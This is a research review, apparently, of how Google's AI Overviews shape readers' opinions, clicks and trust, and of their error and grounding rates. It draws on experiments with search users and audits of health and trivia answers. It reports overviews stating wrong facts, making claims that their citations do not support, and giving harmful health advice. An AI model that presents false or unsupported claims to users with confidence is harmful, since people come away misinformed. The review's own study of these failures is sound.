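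Finally, the study measured attitudes, which are not quite the same as beliefs. Participants judged whether drinking raw milk was wise or foolish. Nobody asked them whether it prevents asthma, which the benefit summary suggested. The headache sufferer from the first section wants to know whether a particular pill is safe for him, and we can infer little about whether he will take it from an average shift of 0.4 points on a six-point scale.

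### What a summary adds to a ranking

Search engines could influence opinions long before they wrote any answers, by choosing which pages to list first. Epstein and Robertson (2015) ran five randomized experiments with 4,556 undecided voters, some of whom saw rankings that favored one candidate. The slanted rankings shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, and by as much as 80% in some demographic groups. Participants were generally unaware of it. Epstein and Robertson called this the search engine manipulation effect. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) tested whether it extends beyond elections, with 1,137 US residents.

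Findings about undecided readers may not apply to people who already hold a view. In an experiment reported in *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023), 203 people with existing views on a debated topic saw either balanced or slanted search results, and the researchers found no evidence of systematic opinion change. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) likewise notes that people with strong prior attitudes are unlikely to change their minds. Yiwei Xu et al. did not record what participants thought beforehand, so their average effect could combine a larger effect on undecided participants with almost none on committed ones.

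The 20% shift in votes and the *d* of 0.25 don't show that rankings are stronger than summaries, because the two figures use different units and the experiments changed different things. Epstein and Robertson biased the order of the search results. Yiwei Xu et al. shuffled a balanced list, so that it favored no side on average, and added a summary of about 100 words. The summary changed opinions even though the opposing evidence was still on the page. Unlike a ranking, which works through the pages people choose to read, a summary can influence them before they open any page.

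Google's featured snippets, its older answer boxes, are a closer comparison. In *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) tested them on 182 people without strong views on debated topics such as school uniforms. Participants tended to adopt the position presented in the snippet. They also used its reasoning to explain their opinions, an effect that a rating scale from bad to good would not measure.

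In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) examined answer boxes and a voice assistant's spoken replies in three experiments with 1,736 Americans. They concluded that giving people "the answer" is a powerful form of influence in its own right.

Much of an overview's effect on readers may come from the box and its position, and little from AI. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to show people the same words both as an AI summary and as a passage from a website. Yiwei Xu et al. did not do this, since their control page had no box.

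AI changes how often answer boxes appear in search results and what they can contain. In *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements*, Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022) cite an estimate that featured snippets appeared in 13% to 27% of searches. Agarwal and Sen found AI overviews on about 42% of searches in early 2026. A model can also produce a slant that none of its sources has, whereas a snippet can only repeat what a website has published.

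### AI summaries of product reviews

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used Amazon's review summaries to fill one of the gaps in the search study. They asked 278 Americans to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants saw the product description first, then either the AI summary or a set of customer reviews, and then the other. They rated the product after each stage, so the researchers could track how each person's opinion changed.

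The team took real Amazon summaries and reversed the praise or criticism in them, so that a summary calling a camera's autofocus fast became one calling it slow. Readers' opinions generally followed the summary, and negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. The search experiment found a similar pattern for intentions and policies, which now seems somewhat less likely to be chance, although warning people about a bad camera is very different from warning them about a contested health question.

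Reading order mattered most. An AI summary influenced people more when they read it before the customer reviews than after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when the summary and reviews disagreed, people sided more with the reviews. If the same holds for search, the links under an AI overview could undo some of its effect, but only for people who read them.

Participants consistently rated the customer reviews as more helpful than the AI summary, even when the summary had influenced them more. People's own accounts of what influenced them are therefore poor evidence that a summary had no effect.

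### False beliefs, and beliefs that last

A summary could also leave people better informed than an ordinary search would, since ordinary search can itself mislead. Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation* describes experiments in which people judged whether news articles were accurate. Those encouraged to search online first were about 20% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

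There is some evidence that people learn well from AI summaries. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that people given AI-written summaries of historical events scored higher on a knowledge test than people who read expert blog posts or Wikipedia articles. The summaries were the kind people get from a chatbot, not a search page. Aral and colleagues review two randomized experiments in which AI search tools halved the time people needed for a task, with accuracy similar to traditional search when the model was correct. Those participants also knew they were using AI. None of these studies tested whether a correct overview can change a false belief someone already holds.

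An incorrect summary can apparently do the reverse, even when people have seen the truth for themselves. Sim, Eiger and Kohno tested this in September 2026 with a 25-second animation of a car hitting a pedestrian. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that participants who then read an AI summary with a wrong detail tended to remember the scene as the summary described it. The researchers also asked two consumer AI systems for neutral summaries of this clip and a near-identical one, and 19 of the 20 summaries they received left out the collision. The experiment did not involve search, but people who look up a drug or a senator usually have much less knowledge of their own to check a summary against than participants who had watched the clip.

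Researchers don't know how long any of these changes last. Yiwei Xu et al. asked their questions right after readers viewed the page, and Wang and colleagues asked theirs between stages of a ten-minute survey. No published experiment on search summaries seems to have included a follow-up weeks later.

The experiments on real searches did not measure whether summaries changed what readers believed, though they could have. For *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, Agarwal and Sen registered clicks, scrolling, time on the page and opinions of the search experience as outcomes. *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*, a field experiment that Lazuk (2026) summarizes in *Examining New Research*, came closer by measuring trust. Its 1,100 participants searched Google in their everyday browsing, and those whom the researchers switched to AI Mode alone came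 to trust the information they found on Google less. The study also measured clicks and satisfaction, but not what participants believed about the subjects they had looked up.

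## Why do readers trust the summary, and do they check it?

Few readers check an AI Overview by opening another page, and seeing an overview leads people to open fewer pages, though it is harder to establish why.

### What people click when the overview is missing

The best evidence on clicks comes from an experiment in which Agarwal and Sen secretly hid overviews from some searchers. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer and agreed to install an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it removed every overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Both groups were picked at random. The extension sent the remaining 295 people to AI Mode. People in the first two groups searched as they normally would, so any overview they saw was unrequested.

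When Google produced an overview, people who saw it clicked on outside websites an average of 0.38 times per search, not counting ads. When the extension hid the overview, people clicked 0.61 times, so showing it reduced clicks by about 38%. On searches that produced no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as we would expect if the overview caused the difference.

Seeing an overview made people 33% more likely to end a search without opening any result (a "zero-click" search). Out of every 100 searches that produced an overview, 72 ended this way when people could see it and 54 when they couldn't. The overview therefore accounts for 18 of the 72, and the rest would have ended without a click anyway, perhaps often because a line of text under an ordinary link already gave the answer.

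A June revision of the paper changed the figures only slightly, to a 39.8% fall in clicks and a 34.5% rise in zero-click searches. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the revision also separates searches by purpose. The effect was large when people wanted information, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero when they were shopping or trying to reach a particular website.

### What a missing click means

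Agarwal and Sen measured what people clicked, not what they believed. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, from Agarwal's own institution, the Indian School of Business, says that users "were content with the answers on Google's own page". That may be true of many of them, but click data can't distinguish credulous readers from well-informed ones, because both can leave without clicking.

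The survey at the end of the experiment doesn't settle it either. Both groups rated their satisfaction with Google at about 4 out of 5, and gave similar ratings for information quality and ease of finding it. The survey could detect dissatisfaction, since people sent to AI Mode rated their satisfaction more than a point lower, even though many who disliked it had already dropped out. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews reduce visits to websites without measurably improving the search experience. But satisfaction is a poor test of whether an overview misled anyone, because people who believe a wrong answer don't know they were misled.

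In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Frommholz (2026) had thirty participants try a search engine for social-science literature with and without AI summaries. Participants tended to report more satisfaction and more confidence in their decisions with the summaries, but with so few people the differences could easily be due to chance.

Overviews probably replaced some visits in which people would have read something. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between people who saw overviews and people for whom they were hidden in how long they stayed on the pages they opened or how often they left almost at once. If overviews had mainly replaced brief glances at a page, hiding them should have produced many short visits.

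Trust in AI does not clearly explain who stopped clicking. Participants rated their trust in AI-generated information before the experiment. Hiding the overview added 0.27 clicks per search among those with high trust and 0.19 among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer for comfort with AI tools (0.28 against 0.15) and for age. People over 37 made 0.32 more clicks per search when the overview was hidden, compared with 0.18 more for younger people, so older searchers seem to rely more on overviews when they appear.

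### How rarely people open the sources

Pew Research Center studied the browsing records of 900 panelists. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

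Google dismissed Pew's analysis as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reports. The objection is partly fair, because Pew compared different searches. Overviews tend to appear for full questions, and someone who asks a simple question might not click much anyway. Chapekis and colleagues later adjusted for the length and phrasing of each search and for how often each person usually clicks. The gap in clicks remained, though they don't claim that the summaries caused it. Agarwal and Sen's random assignment provides much stronger evidence that the summaries did.

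The two studies disagree about how much people click overall. Nearly half the searches in Agarwal and Sen's group without overviews led to an outside website, compared with Pew's 15%. Pew probably undercounted, because it counted a click only if the next page a person visited matched a link in its April rerun of the search. It would have missed links that had since dropped off the page. That affects the overall click rate more than the comparison between pages with and without a summary.

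Links inside the overview get slightly more use in Agarwal and Sen's data, where they account for about 8% of clicks, but this is still very little checking. Layout may be part of the reason. Chapekis and colleagues point out that a phone may show no sources until the reader presses "Show more". Click counts also leave out any checking done on the results page itself. The headache sufferer could compare the overview with the text under the ordinary links, see that a hospital and a pharmacy agree with it, and leave satisfied without opening anything.

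### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates that Wikipedia lost visitors because of overviews, even though it is one of the sources they cite most often. If citations sent many readers onward, Wikipedia should have gained visitors. Google introduced overviews for Americans in May 2024 but not, that year, for people in Germany or France. For about half a million articles, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared monthly visits from search engines to the English version with those to the German version. After the launch, English visits fell by 5.45% relative to German ones. A similar comparison with French showed a 4.82% fall. Together these estimates imply about 100 million fewer visits to English Wikipedia each month.

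Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and only some American searches produced an overview, so the effect where an overview appeared was presumably larger than 5%. The estimate also assumes that English and German traffic would have kept moving in step if Google had changed nothing, which nobody can verify. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that their result holds if other influences after the launch pushed the two apart by up to 40% of the largest gap that opened before it (35% for French), but bigger disturbances could erase it. A shorter comparison with Japanese articles gave a fall of 16.5%, so the direction of the effect looks more certain than its size.

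People who no longer visit Wikipedia may still be learning from it through a model's paraphrase, but they don't see the rest of the article, including any qualifications the paraphrase left out.

### Do readers trust text more or less when they know AI wrote it?

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran the largest experiment on trust. Their participants were 4,927 American adults, matched to the population on age, gender and ethnicity. In March and April 2024, they showed these participants Google's AI answers to nine questions. Five were about policy debates, such as whether gun control reduces crime, and the other four were about inflation, jobs replaced by AI, adult vaccines and climate change.

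Participants did not choose to consult AI. Li and Aral assigned each of them at random to one of six groups, all of which read the same words:

| Group | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| AI answer | The text alone, with a statement that AI had written it |
| Traditional search | The text styled as an ordinary Google answer box, with a statement that AI had not written it |
| References | The AI answer with clickable links to sources |
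| Confidence highlighting | The AI answer with well-supported statements in green and doubtful ones in orange, or only the doubtful ones marked |
| Feedback | The AI answer with the share of users who supposedly found such answers helpful |
| Explanation | The AI answer after a short account of how the feature works, with its pros and cons |

After each answer, participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was, on scales from 1 to 7. Their trust score was the average of the five ratings, with the bias rating reversed.

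Li and Aral report that people trust AI search less than traditional search, but the difference was 0.04 points out of 7 and failed one of their own checks. When they randomly reshuffled the group labels 500 times, about 27% of the shuffles produced a difference that large. A safer reading is that telling people an AI wrote the text made almost no difference to how much they trusted it. It did make them slightly less willing to share the text with a friend, by 0.14 points, and that result passed the same check.

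So labeling the box more clearly might not make readers much more skeptical. However, Li and Aral collected their data before Google launched AI Overviews and its early mistakes became widely known. People told today that an AI wrote an answer may react differently.

### Citations raise trust, including bad ones

Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points, a small effect (*d* of roughly 0.07, estimated from the spread of the scores). The effect was larger among people without a college degree.

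Li and Aral also made a second version of seven of the nine answers, in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Each person in the references group saw three of these altered answers and trusted them about as much as the intact ones. The difference was 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. People whose first answer contained a bad link didn't trust that answer less either, although they spent the most time on it.

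The researchers changed one link and left the text alone. They showed that a bad citation reduces trust in an answer only slightly, and readers who never open a link can't tell that it is broken. They did not show that citations make people believe false statements.

One answer in the materials happened to be wrong, which brings it closer to the worrying case. Google's real answer about how governments fight inflation included tax cuts and higher public spending, which are remedies for deflation, or falling prices, and it cited an article about fighting deflation. Links still raised trust in this answer by a statistically significant amount. They did so for only three of the nine questions, so this one result is weak evidence, but anyone who looked closely at the source should have seen from its subject that something was wrong.

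### Four explanations for trust

The evidence for a citation effect fits the idea that readers treat links as a sign of reliability. A writer who names sources seems to have done the work and to be willing to be checked, so the links reassure even people who don't follow them. This signal has some value, since Haofei Xu et al. found that the sites overviews cite are more credible than the other first-page results, although that doesn't show whether the cited pages support the particular claims.

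Experiments also suggest that position matters. Yiwei Xu et al. found a stronger effect on attitudes at the top of the page, and Wang and colleagues found that reading order had an influence in their shopping experiment. Agarwal and Sen's click data are consistent with these findings. Hiding an overview at the top of the page nearly doubled clicks, from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding one lower down made no difference. But Google decides where each overview goes, so the searches with lower overviews may have differed in other ways.

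These results show that position affects attention and opinion, but they don't show that people trust a statement more because it is at the top. An overview there could have more influence just because more people read it first.

Fluency is also a plausible explanation, but there is much less evidence for it. Smooth, confident prose is easy to read, and people may take that ease as a sign that the writer knows the subject. *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people often misplaced their trust in a chatbot because it was easy to use and its answers seemed perfect. Those people could choose between the chatbot and ordinary search, so the study is weak evidence about readers who never asked for AI. Li and Aral kept the wording identical across groups, which suited their study but meant they could not test fluency. Such a test would need two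 versions of an answer with the same facts, one polished and one clumsy.

The last explanation is that people carry over their trust in the search engine to the summary. Someone who has relied on Google for twenty years may trust whatever appears at the top of its page. This would explain why it mattered so little whether Li and Aral told people that an AI had written the text, since the answer looked like Google's either way. This is still a guess, which researchers could test by showing people the same summary under Google's name and under an unknown company's. Neither Li and Aral nor Yiwei Xu et al. did this.

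### When the answer is wrong

Trusting an accurate summary is sensible and saves time. The problem is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong.

Bink and colleagues ran a health-search experiment in which they assigned 261 people one of three medical questions, such as whether traction helps lower back pain, and let them search freely and open real websites. One group saw only links. A second group also saw an AI Overview that the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer. A third group saw the misleading overview together with a chatbot that wouldn't answer the medical question but encouraged them to check information, for example by leaving a page to see what other sources say about it. The overview appeared without participants asking for it, which makes this one of the few experiments on errors in AI summaries that resemble ordinary Google use.

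The coaching did not significantly improve people's answers, and it did not get them to explore the search results more. Many had thoughtful conversations with the chatbot, but this left less time for reading other pages. Some also wanted a quick answer more than a lesson. Each group had fewer than a hundred people, which may have been too few to detect a modest benefit.

Most other experiments on over-reliance study people who knowingly use AI for a task, so they apply to search only by analogy. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of this research, describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Source citations, however, were associated with less over-reliance.

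This seems to conflict with Li and Aral, but both results can be true. A citation reassures readers who don't open it and helps those who do to catch a mistake. Many readers may open citations in an experiment built around checking answers, but on Google, people open a link inside the summary on only about 1% of visits.

### Do warnings and confidence markings help?

A general warning seems to do little. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that disclaimers on AI-generated information did not substantially reduce people's trust in it or their sense that it was correct. Some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence by making the AI seem aware of its limitations. People who often use AI tools may also have stopped noticing disclaimers, as they do with banner advertisements. The study's participants were judging AI content with a disclaimer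 attached rather than searching the web. Li and Aral gave readers an explanation that said AI answers can misrepresent facts but also praised Google's safeguards. It had no effect on average trust either.

Marking the doubtful sentences works better, at least at lowering trust. In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting lowered trust scores by an average of 0.16 points. Most of that drop probably came from answers marked only in orange, which people trusted 0.34 points less than answers marked in both orange and green. Li and Aral write in their abstract that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but the experiment can't support that claim because no group saw answers marked only in green.

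Lower trust is an improvement only if readers doubt the statements that are false. In an invented example, 90 of 100 summaries are correct and a reader believes all 100. A warning then makes the reader reject 20 at random, which on average means rejecting 2 wrong summaries and 18 correct ones. Over-reliance has gone down, but the reader is no better at telling correct summaries from wrong ones. Li and Aral asked readers to rate each answer as a whole, so they could not tell whether readers doubted the orange sentences and kept believing the green ones.

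*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* tested three ways to reduce over-reliance on AI advice: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that hinted at the answer without stating it. The 400 participants worked on logic puzzles and visual estimates with advice from an AI, which is closer to consulting a chatbot than to reading a search summary. Each method reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but none generally made people better at telling good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have.

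Agarwal and Sen suggest making source links much more prominent, mainly to send publishers more visitors. This could also help readers check the summary. But links raise trust even among people who don't open them, so if prominent links don't lead to many more clicks, they could make readers more confident in the summary without helping them judge whether it is right.

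## How often are the summaries wrong?

About one in eleven AI Overviews gave a wrong answer in the best-known test of factual questions in early 2026. Other researchers report figures that sound much worse, largely because they measured something other than whether the answer was true.

An overview can be false, unsupported by its sources, incomplete, or based on poor sources, such as a supplement shop's blog when a hospital's website was available. It can do well on any of these four measures and badly on the rest, so there is no single error rate.

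### Right answers to trivia questions

The New York Times commissioned Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, to test the overviews for its article *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions with known answers. In October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, 15% of the answers were wrong. In February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3, 9% were wrong.

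Google made one mistake even though it had found the right source, while better sources might have prevented another. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a question about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma and the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Google found the right website, which listed him as a member, but still answered that there was no record of his induction. Google also said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 instead of 1986, citing a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that conflicted with one another.

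A Google spokesperson told The Deep View that Oumi's study had "serious holes" (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026). Google objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, that the benchmark was old and full of errors, and that its questions were unlike real searches.

The objection to AI grading matters little for the 91% figure, because OpenAI's GPT-5 only had to judge whether an overview contained a known answer, such as a year. Judging whether a web page supports a whole paragraph is much harder, so the objection is more serious for Oumi's results on grounding.

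Mistakes in the benchmark's answer key could make a correct overview look wrong. Google prefers its own version, which has fact-checked answers to about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. If the same is true of overviews, mistakes in the answer key might explain a third of the 9% error rate, but probably not most of it.

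Google's complaint about the choice of questions is stronger. OpenAI kept questions that at least one AI model had failed, so they are harder than typical searches. However, Oumi marked only the answer to the question. An overview with the right year and two false sentences after it counted as correct, so the share of overviews containing any false statement could be higher than 9%.

### Where "millions of errors an hour" comes from

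News coverage turned the 9% into very large totals. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* calculated that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. The formula behind such totals is:

wrong overviews per hour = (searches per year ÷ 8,760) × activation rate × error rate

Google reports five trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. If every search produced an overview and 9% of the overviews were wrong, Google would display about 51 million wrong answers an hour. If overviews appeared for only 13.7% of searches, the rate for trending searches, the total would be about 7 million. At Agarwal and Sen's rate of 42%, it would be about 22 million.

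Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives a figure of up to 225 billion false summaries a year, or nearly 26 million an hour. The formula produces that figure if half of all searches have an overview. The number of searches is also uncertain, but it matters less. Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* cites an outside estimate of 5.9 trillion searches a year, which would raise every total by 18%.

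None of these totals measures real harm. They are calculated by applying an error rate from deliberately difficult trivia to every Google search, including searches for football scores. They also count a wrong museum date the same as a wrong dose, and include overviews that nobody read. Google probably does display a great many wrong answers because it displays so many answers, but these totals can't be used to work out how many people come away misinformed or about what.

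### Do the cited pages support the text?

Although overviews became more accurate between Oumi's two rounds, their links supported them less well. Oumi called a correct answer ungrounded if the linked sources did not fully support the overview. In October, 37% of correct answers were ungrounded, and by February the figure was 56%. Multiplying the share of correct answers by the share of those that were grounded gives the share of overviews that were both:

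- October 2025: 85% × 63% ≈ 54%
- February 2026: 91% × 44% ≈ 40%

Oumi's own figure for February is 39%. Readers had become more likely to get the right answer, but less likely to be able to confirm everything else in the summary.

Haofei Xu et al. checked on a larger scale whether the cited pages support what the overviews say. They used an AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to break 7,491 overviews from their trending searches into 98,020 claims, about 13 per overview, and to compare each claim with the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims, though some only loosely, and did not support the other 11.0%.

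Most of the unsupported claims, 7.0% of all claims, were statements that none of the cited pages mentioned. One overview, for example, told readers they could buy tickets for the Coachella music festival on a site called AXS, which none of its sources named. A cited page contradicted another 2.7% of claims, as when an overview described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon and the source described a flyby. For the remaining 1.4%, the sources disagreed with one another.

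An unsupported claim can still be true, and AXS may well have sold the tickets. The contradictions are more worrying, and someone who reads only the overview can't notice them.

The 11.0% is probably too high for these searches. The researchers' software couldn't read social media pages, so it could mark a claim as unsupported when a cited YouTube video supported it. If the unread pages supported every doubtful claim in overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The true rate could be even lower, because the 5.3% still includes some weather forecasts whose cited pages had changed by the time the software reached them. Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts and agreed with 98. The other two verdicts were too favorable to Google.

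Oumi found that more than half of correct answers were ungrounded, while Haofei Xu et al. found that only a ninth of claims were unsupported. Both can be true because one unsupported claim is enough to make a whole overview count as ungrounded. If every claim had an independent 89% chance of support, only about 22% of overviews with 13 claims would be fully supported (0.89<sup>13</sup>). Haofei Xu et al. found that 41.9% were, close to the 44% of correct answers that Oumi found fully supported in February. Since 41.9% is well above 22%, the unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same overviews.

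The two studies do disagree at the level of individual claims, and a third produced an even lower figure. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues asked Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and checked whether the page cited for each statement supported it.

| Study | Questions | What the checker compared the text with | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | Difficult trivia | The linked passages | 67% of claims |
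| Haofei Xu et al. | Trending searches | The full text of every page the overview cited | 89% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Detailed health questions | The pages cited for that statement | About 57% of cited statements |

Haofei Xu et al. applied the most lenient test. They would accept a claim that the source supported three paragraphs below the linked passage, while Oumi would not. Oumi's stricter test is closer to what a hurried reader would do, but it may understate how much of the text comes from the cited pages.

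The AI checkers also differed. Oumi used HallOumi++, an unreleased version of its model for detecting unsupported claims. It reports that the checker wrongly rejected only about 3% of the claims in 25 accurate overviews. Agnoli and colleagues used a public version and compared it with human judgments on 100 statements. The software and the humans disagreed on 19, and in 16 of those the humans found support that the software had missed. The team raised its estimate of the supported share from 47% to 57%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. If Oumi's newer version is similarly strict, some of the answers it called ungrounded were probably grounded. That strictness would not easily explain why the ungrounded share rose between October and February, unless the checker was stricter with Gemini 3's writing style.

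Good grounding doesn't seem to make overviews more accurate. Agnoli and colleagues found no correlation between how well the citations supported an overview and how well its content scored on physicians' criteria. Overviews with no citations, about 9% of the total, scored about as well as the others. Gemini may write much of the answer from what it learned in training, with links that match only in part, or the software may look for links after the text is written. The study can't distinguish these explanations, but either would fit Oumi's finding that accuracy and grounding moved in opposite directions. A missing or irrelevant source is therefore a reason for readers to look elsewhere, not evidence that the statement is false.

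### What health answers leave out

Unlike a short answer about a museum's opening date, which is either right or wrong, a health answer can be dangerous because of what it omits. Agnoli and colleagues tried to measure this. They took their questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI assembled to test AI models. For each question, physicians had listed what a good answer should include and which mistakes it should avoid. An answer might earn 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, for example, and lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

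An overview's score is the points it earns minus any penalties, as a share of the most points it could earn. Suppose a question has three desirable items worth 7, 5 and 8 points and one dangerous mistake worth −8. An overview that includes only the first item scores 7 out of 20, or 35%. If it also makes the mistake, it scores −1 out of 20, or −5%.

On this measure, the overviews earned 38.2% of the available points overall, 54.2% of those for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. Of the accuracy points they lost, 89% were for missing content and only 11% for stated errors, so the accuracy score does not mean that almost half of the statements were false.

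A low score is also partly due to the test, because physicians wrote its criteria for chatbot answers, which tend to be longer than overviews. Longer overviews scored somewhat higher. OpenAI had earlier graded chatbot models on the same benchmark. People choose to consult chatbots, so those scores are useful here only for judging how hard the test is. The overviews did slightly better than the older chatbot models on accuracy, and worse than the best of them on completeness.

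For 2,065 of the overviews, physicians had named at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer to that question should avoid. The overview made such a claim in 22.2% of these cases. One recommended blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The 22.2% does not apply to all health overviews, because physicians had named no claims to check for in the rest. The overviews that made a named claim were about 13% of the full set, and nobody knows how many of the others contained a mistake that the physicians hadn't anticipated.

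A general check for factual errors missed many claims that physicians had specifically warned against. Overviews passed the check 93.4% of the time, but 28% of those that passed contained such a claim. An auditor who checks only for false statements could therefore rate overviews as much safer than a specialist would.

The overviews did relatively well on emergencies. Of the 413 overviews for questions where the person needed urgent care, 94.9% conveyed this with appropriate urgency, but about 21 did not.

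GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, graded the answers. On a sample of 3,000 examples, it agreed with physicians slightly more often than they agreed with each other. This supports using it as a grader, but also suggests that physicians often disagree about what counts as a good answer. The questions averaged 44 words, far longer than most searches, and most described a medical problem in detail. The main conclusions held when the researchers repeated the analysis with shorter questions, but the scores may still be too pessimistic for someone who types "can I take ibuprofen with high blood pressure".

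*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) used questions closer to that one. In April 2025, Hu, Baumann and colleagues asked Google 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy, based on searches people had made on Bing. They judged the answers by hand, so Google's complaint about AI graders doesn't apply.

The study had no answer key, so it compared Google's AI overviews with its featured snippets, an older kind of answer box, in 322 cases where both appeared on the same page. In about a third of these, the two were inconsistent. Flat contradictions were rare, at 1.8%. One concerned whether pregnant women can eat feta cheese, which can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage. More often the boxes gave different numbers (18.7%), for example for how long a condition lasts, or differed in other ways, such as how serious they made a risk sound. When two boxes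 contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the comparison can't identify which.

Only 11% of the overviews advised readers to consult a health professional, compared with 7% of the snippets. Hu and colleagues consider this a serious gap, but acknowledge that no agreed standard exists for which questions need such advice. A parent who asks when babies start to crawl, for example, doesn't need a doctor. The 11% would be more informative if the team had sorted the questions by risk.

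The code of the results pages also contained 157 overviews that Google had generated and then hidden from readers. These were worse than the visible ones. Only 31% agreed with the featured snippet, compared with 67% of the visible overviews, and some contained anti-vaccination material. Google's filters evidently catch some bad answers before anyone sees them. An audit of the code that didn't check which overviews were visible would count those hidden answers as errors.

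### Are the sources worse than ordinary results?

Researchers disagree about whether overviews cite better or worse websites than those in the search results below them. Aral and colleagues found that overviews cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones. Agnoli and colleagues also found that overviews cited lower-quality sources, but Haofei Xu and colleagues found the opposite. Much of the disagreement depends on how far down the page the comparison goes.

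Haofei Xu et al. used a credibility score from 0 to 1 that combines ratings of news sites by experts and the public. Reuters scores 1.000 and Facebook 0.407. On the full first page, half of the ordinary links led to social media and similar platforms, compared with 14% of the overviews' citations, so the ordinary results had a much lower average. But those links are not all equally prominent. When the researchers looked only at the highest results, the gap shrank and then reversed:

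| Ordinary results included | Average score of overview sources | Average score of ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First 3 | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First 5 | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First 10 | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Full first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

(The overview scores vary slightly because each row includes only searches with enough rated links.)

Agnoli and colleagues compared overviews with the first five ordinary results. On that comparison, Haofei Xu et al. also find overviews very slightly behind, so the two studies agree more than their own summaries suggest. In the health study, ordinary results more often came from government health services and academic hospitals, while overviews leaned toward commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline. Ordinary results scored higher on four of six quality measures, but by less than a fifth of a standard deviation each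 time. Those measures include whether a page names a qualified author, gives dates and discloses its funding, so a page can score well and still be wrong.

Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in their baby care audit. They graded the most common sites by hand and compared the overviews' citations with the whole list of ordinary links. Shops, social media and other low-credibility sites made up 17% of the citations but 35% of the links.

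The result from Aral and colleagues is harder to reconcile, because they too used the full first page. They took their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which mainly rates news outlets and covered only about a fifth of the websites in their data. They also counted medium-credibility sites as low. These choices make the finding less certain, but may not explain it. When Haofei Xu et al. applied factuality ratings from the same service to their own searches, overviews still scored better. A measure based on how news sites link to one another showed no clear difference.

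The remaining possible explanations are that Google improved its choice of sources between the two studies, or that it chooses better sources for trending topics than for the standing questions on Aral and colleagues' list. To find out, someone would have to run both sets of searches on the same day and score them the same way.

Overviews probably cite sites of similar or slightly lower quality than the first few links a reader would otherwise click. The difference probably matters less than what the overview does with the information. Haofei Xu et al. found that better sources did little to reduce unsupported claims, and in the health study, source quality was only weakly related to answer quality.

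### Would the ordinary links have been better?

How worrying a 9% error rate is depends on how often ordinary search results lead people to the right answer. It would be alarming if they did so 99% of the time, but good news if they did so only 80% of the time. The Decoder points out that the Oumi test did not make this comparison. Agnoli and colleagues compared the sources but did not grade the ordinary pages against the physicians' criteria, so we don't know from their study whether a patient who read the first five links would have learned more or avoided the dangerous claims.

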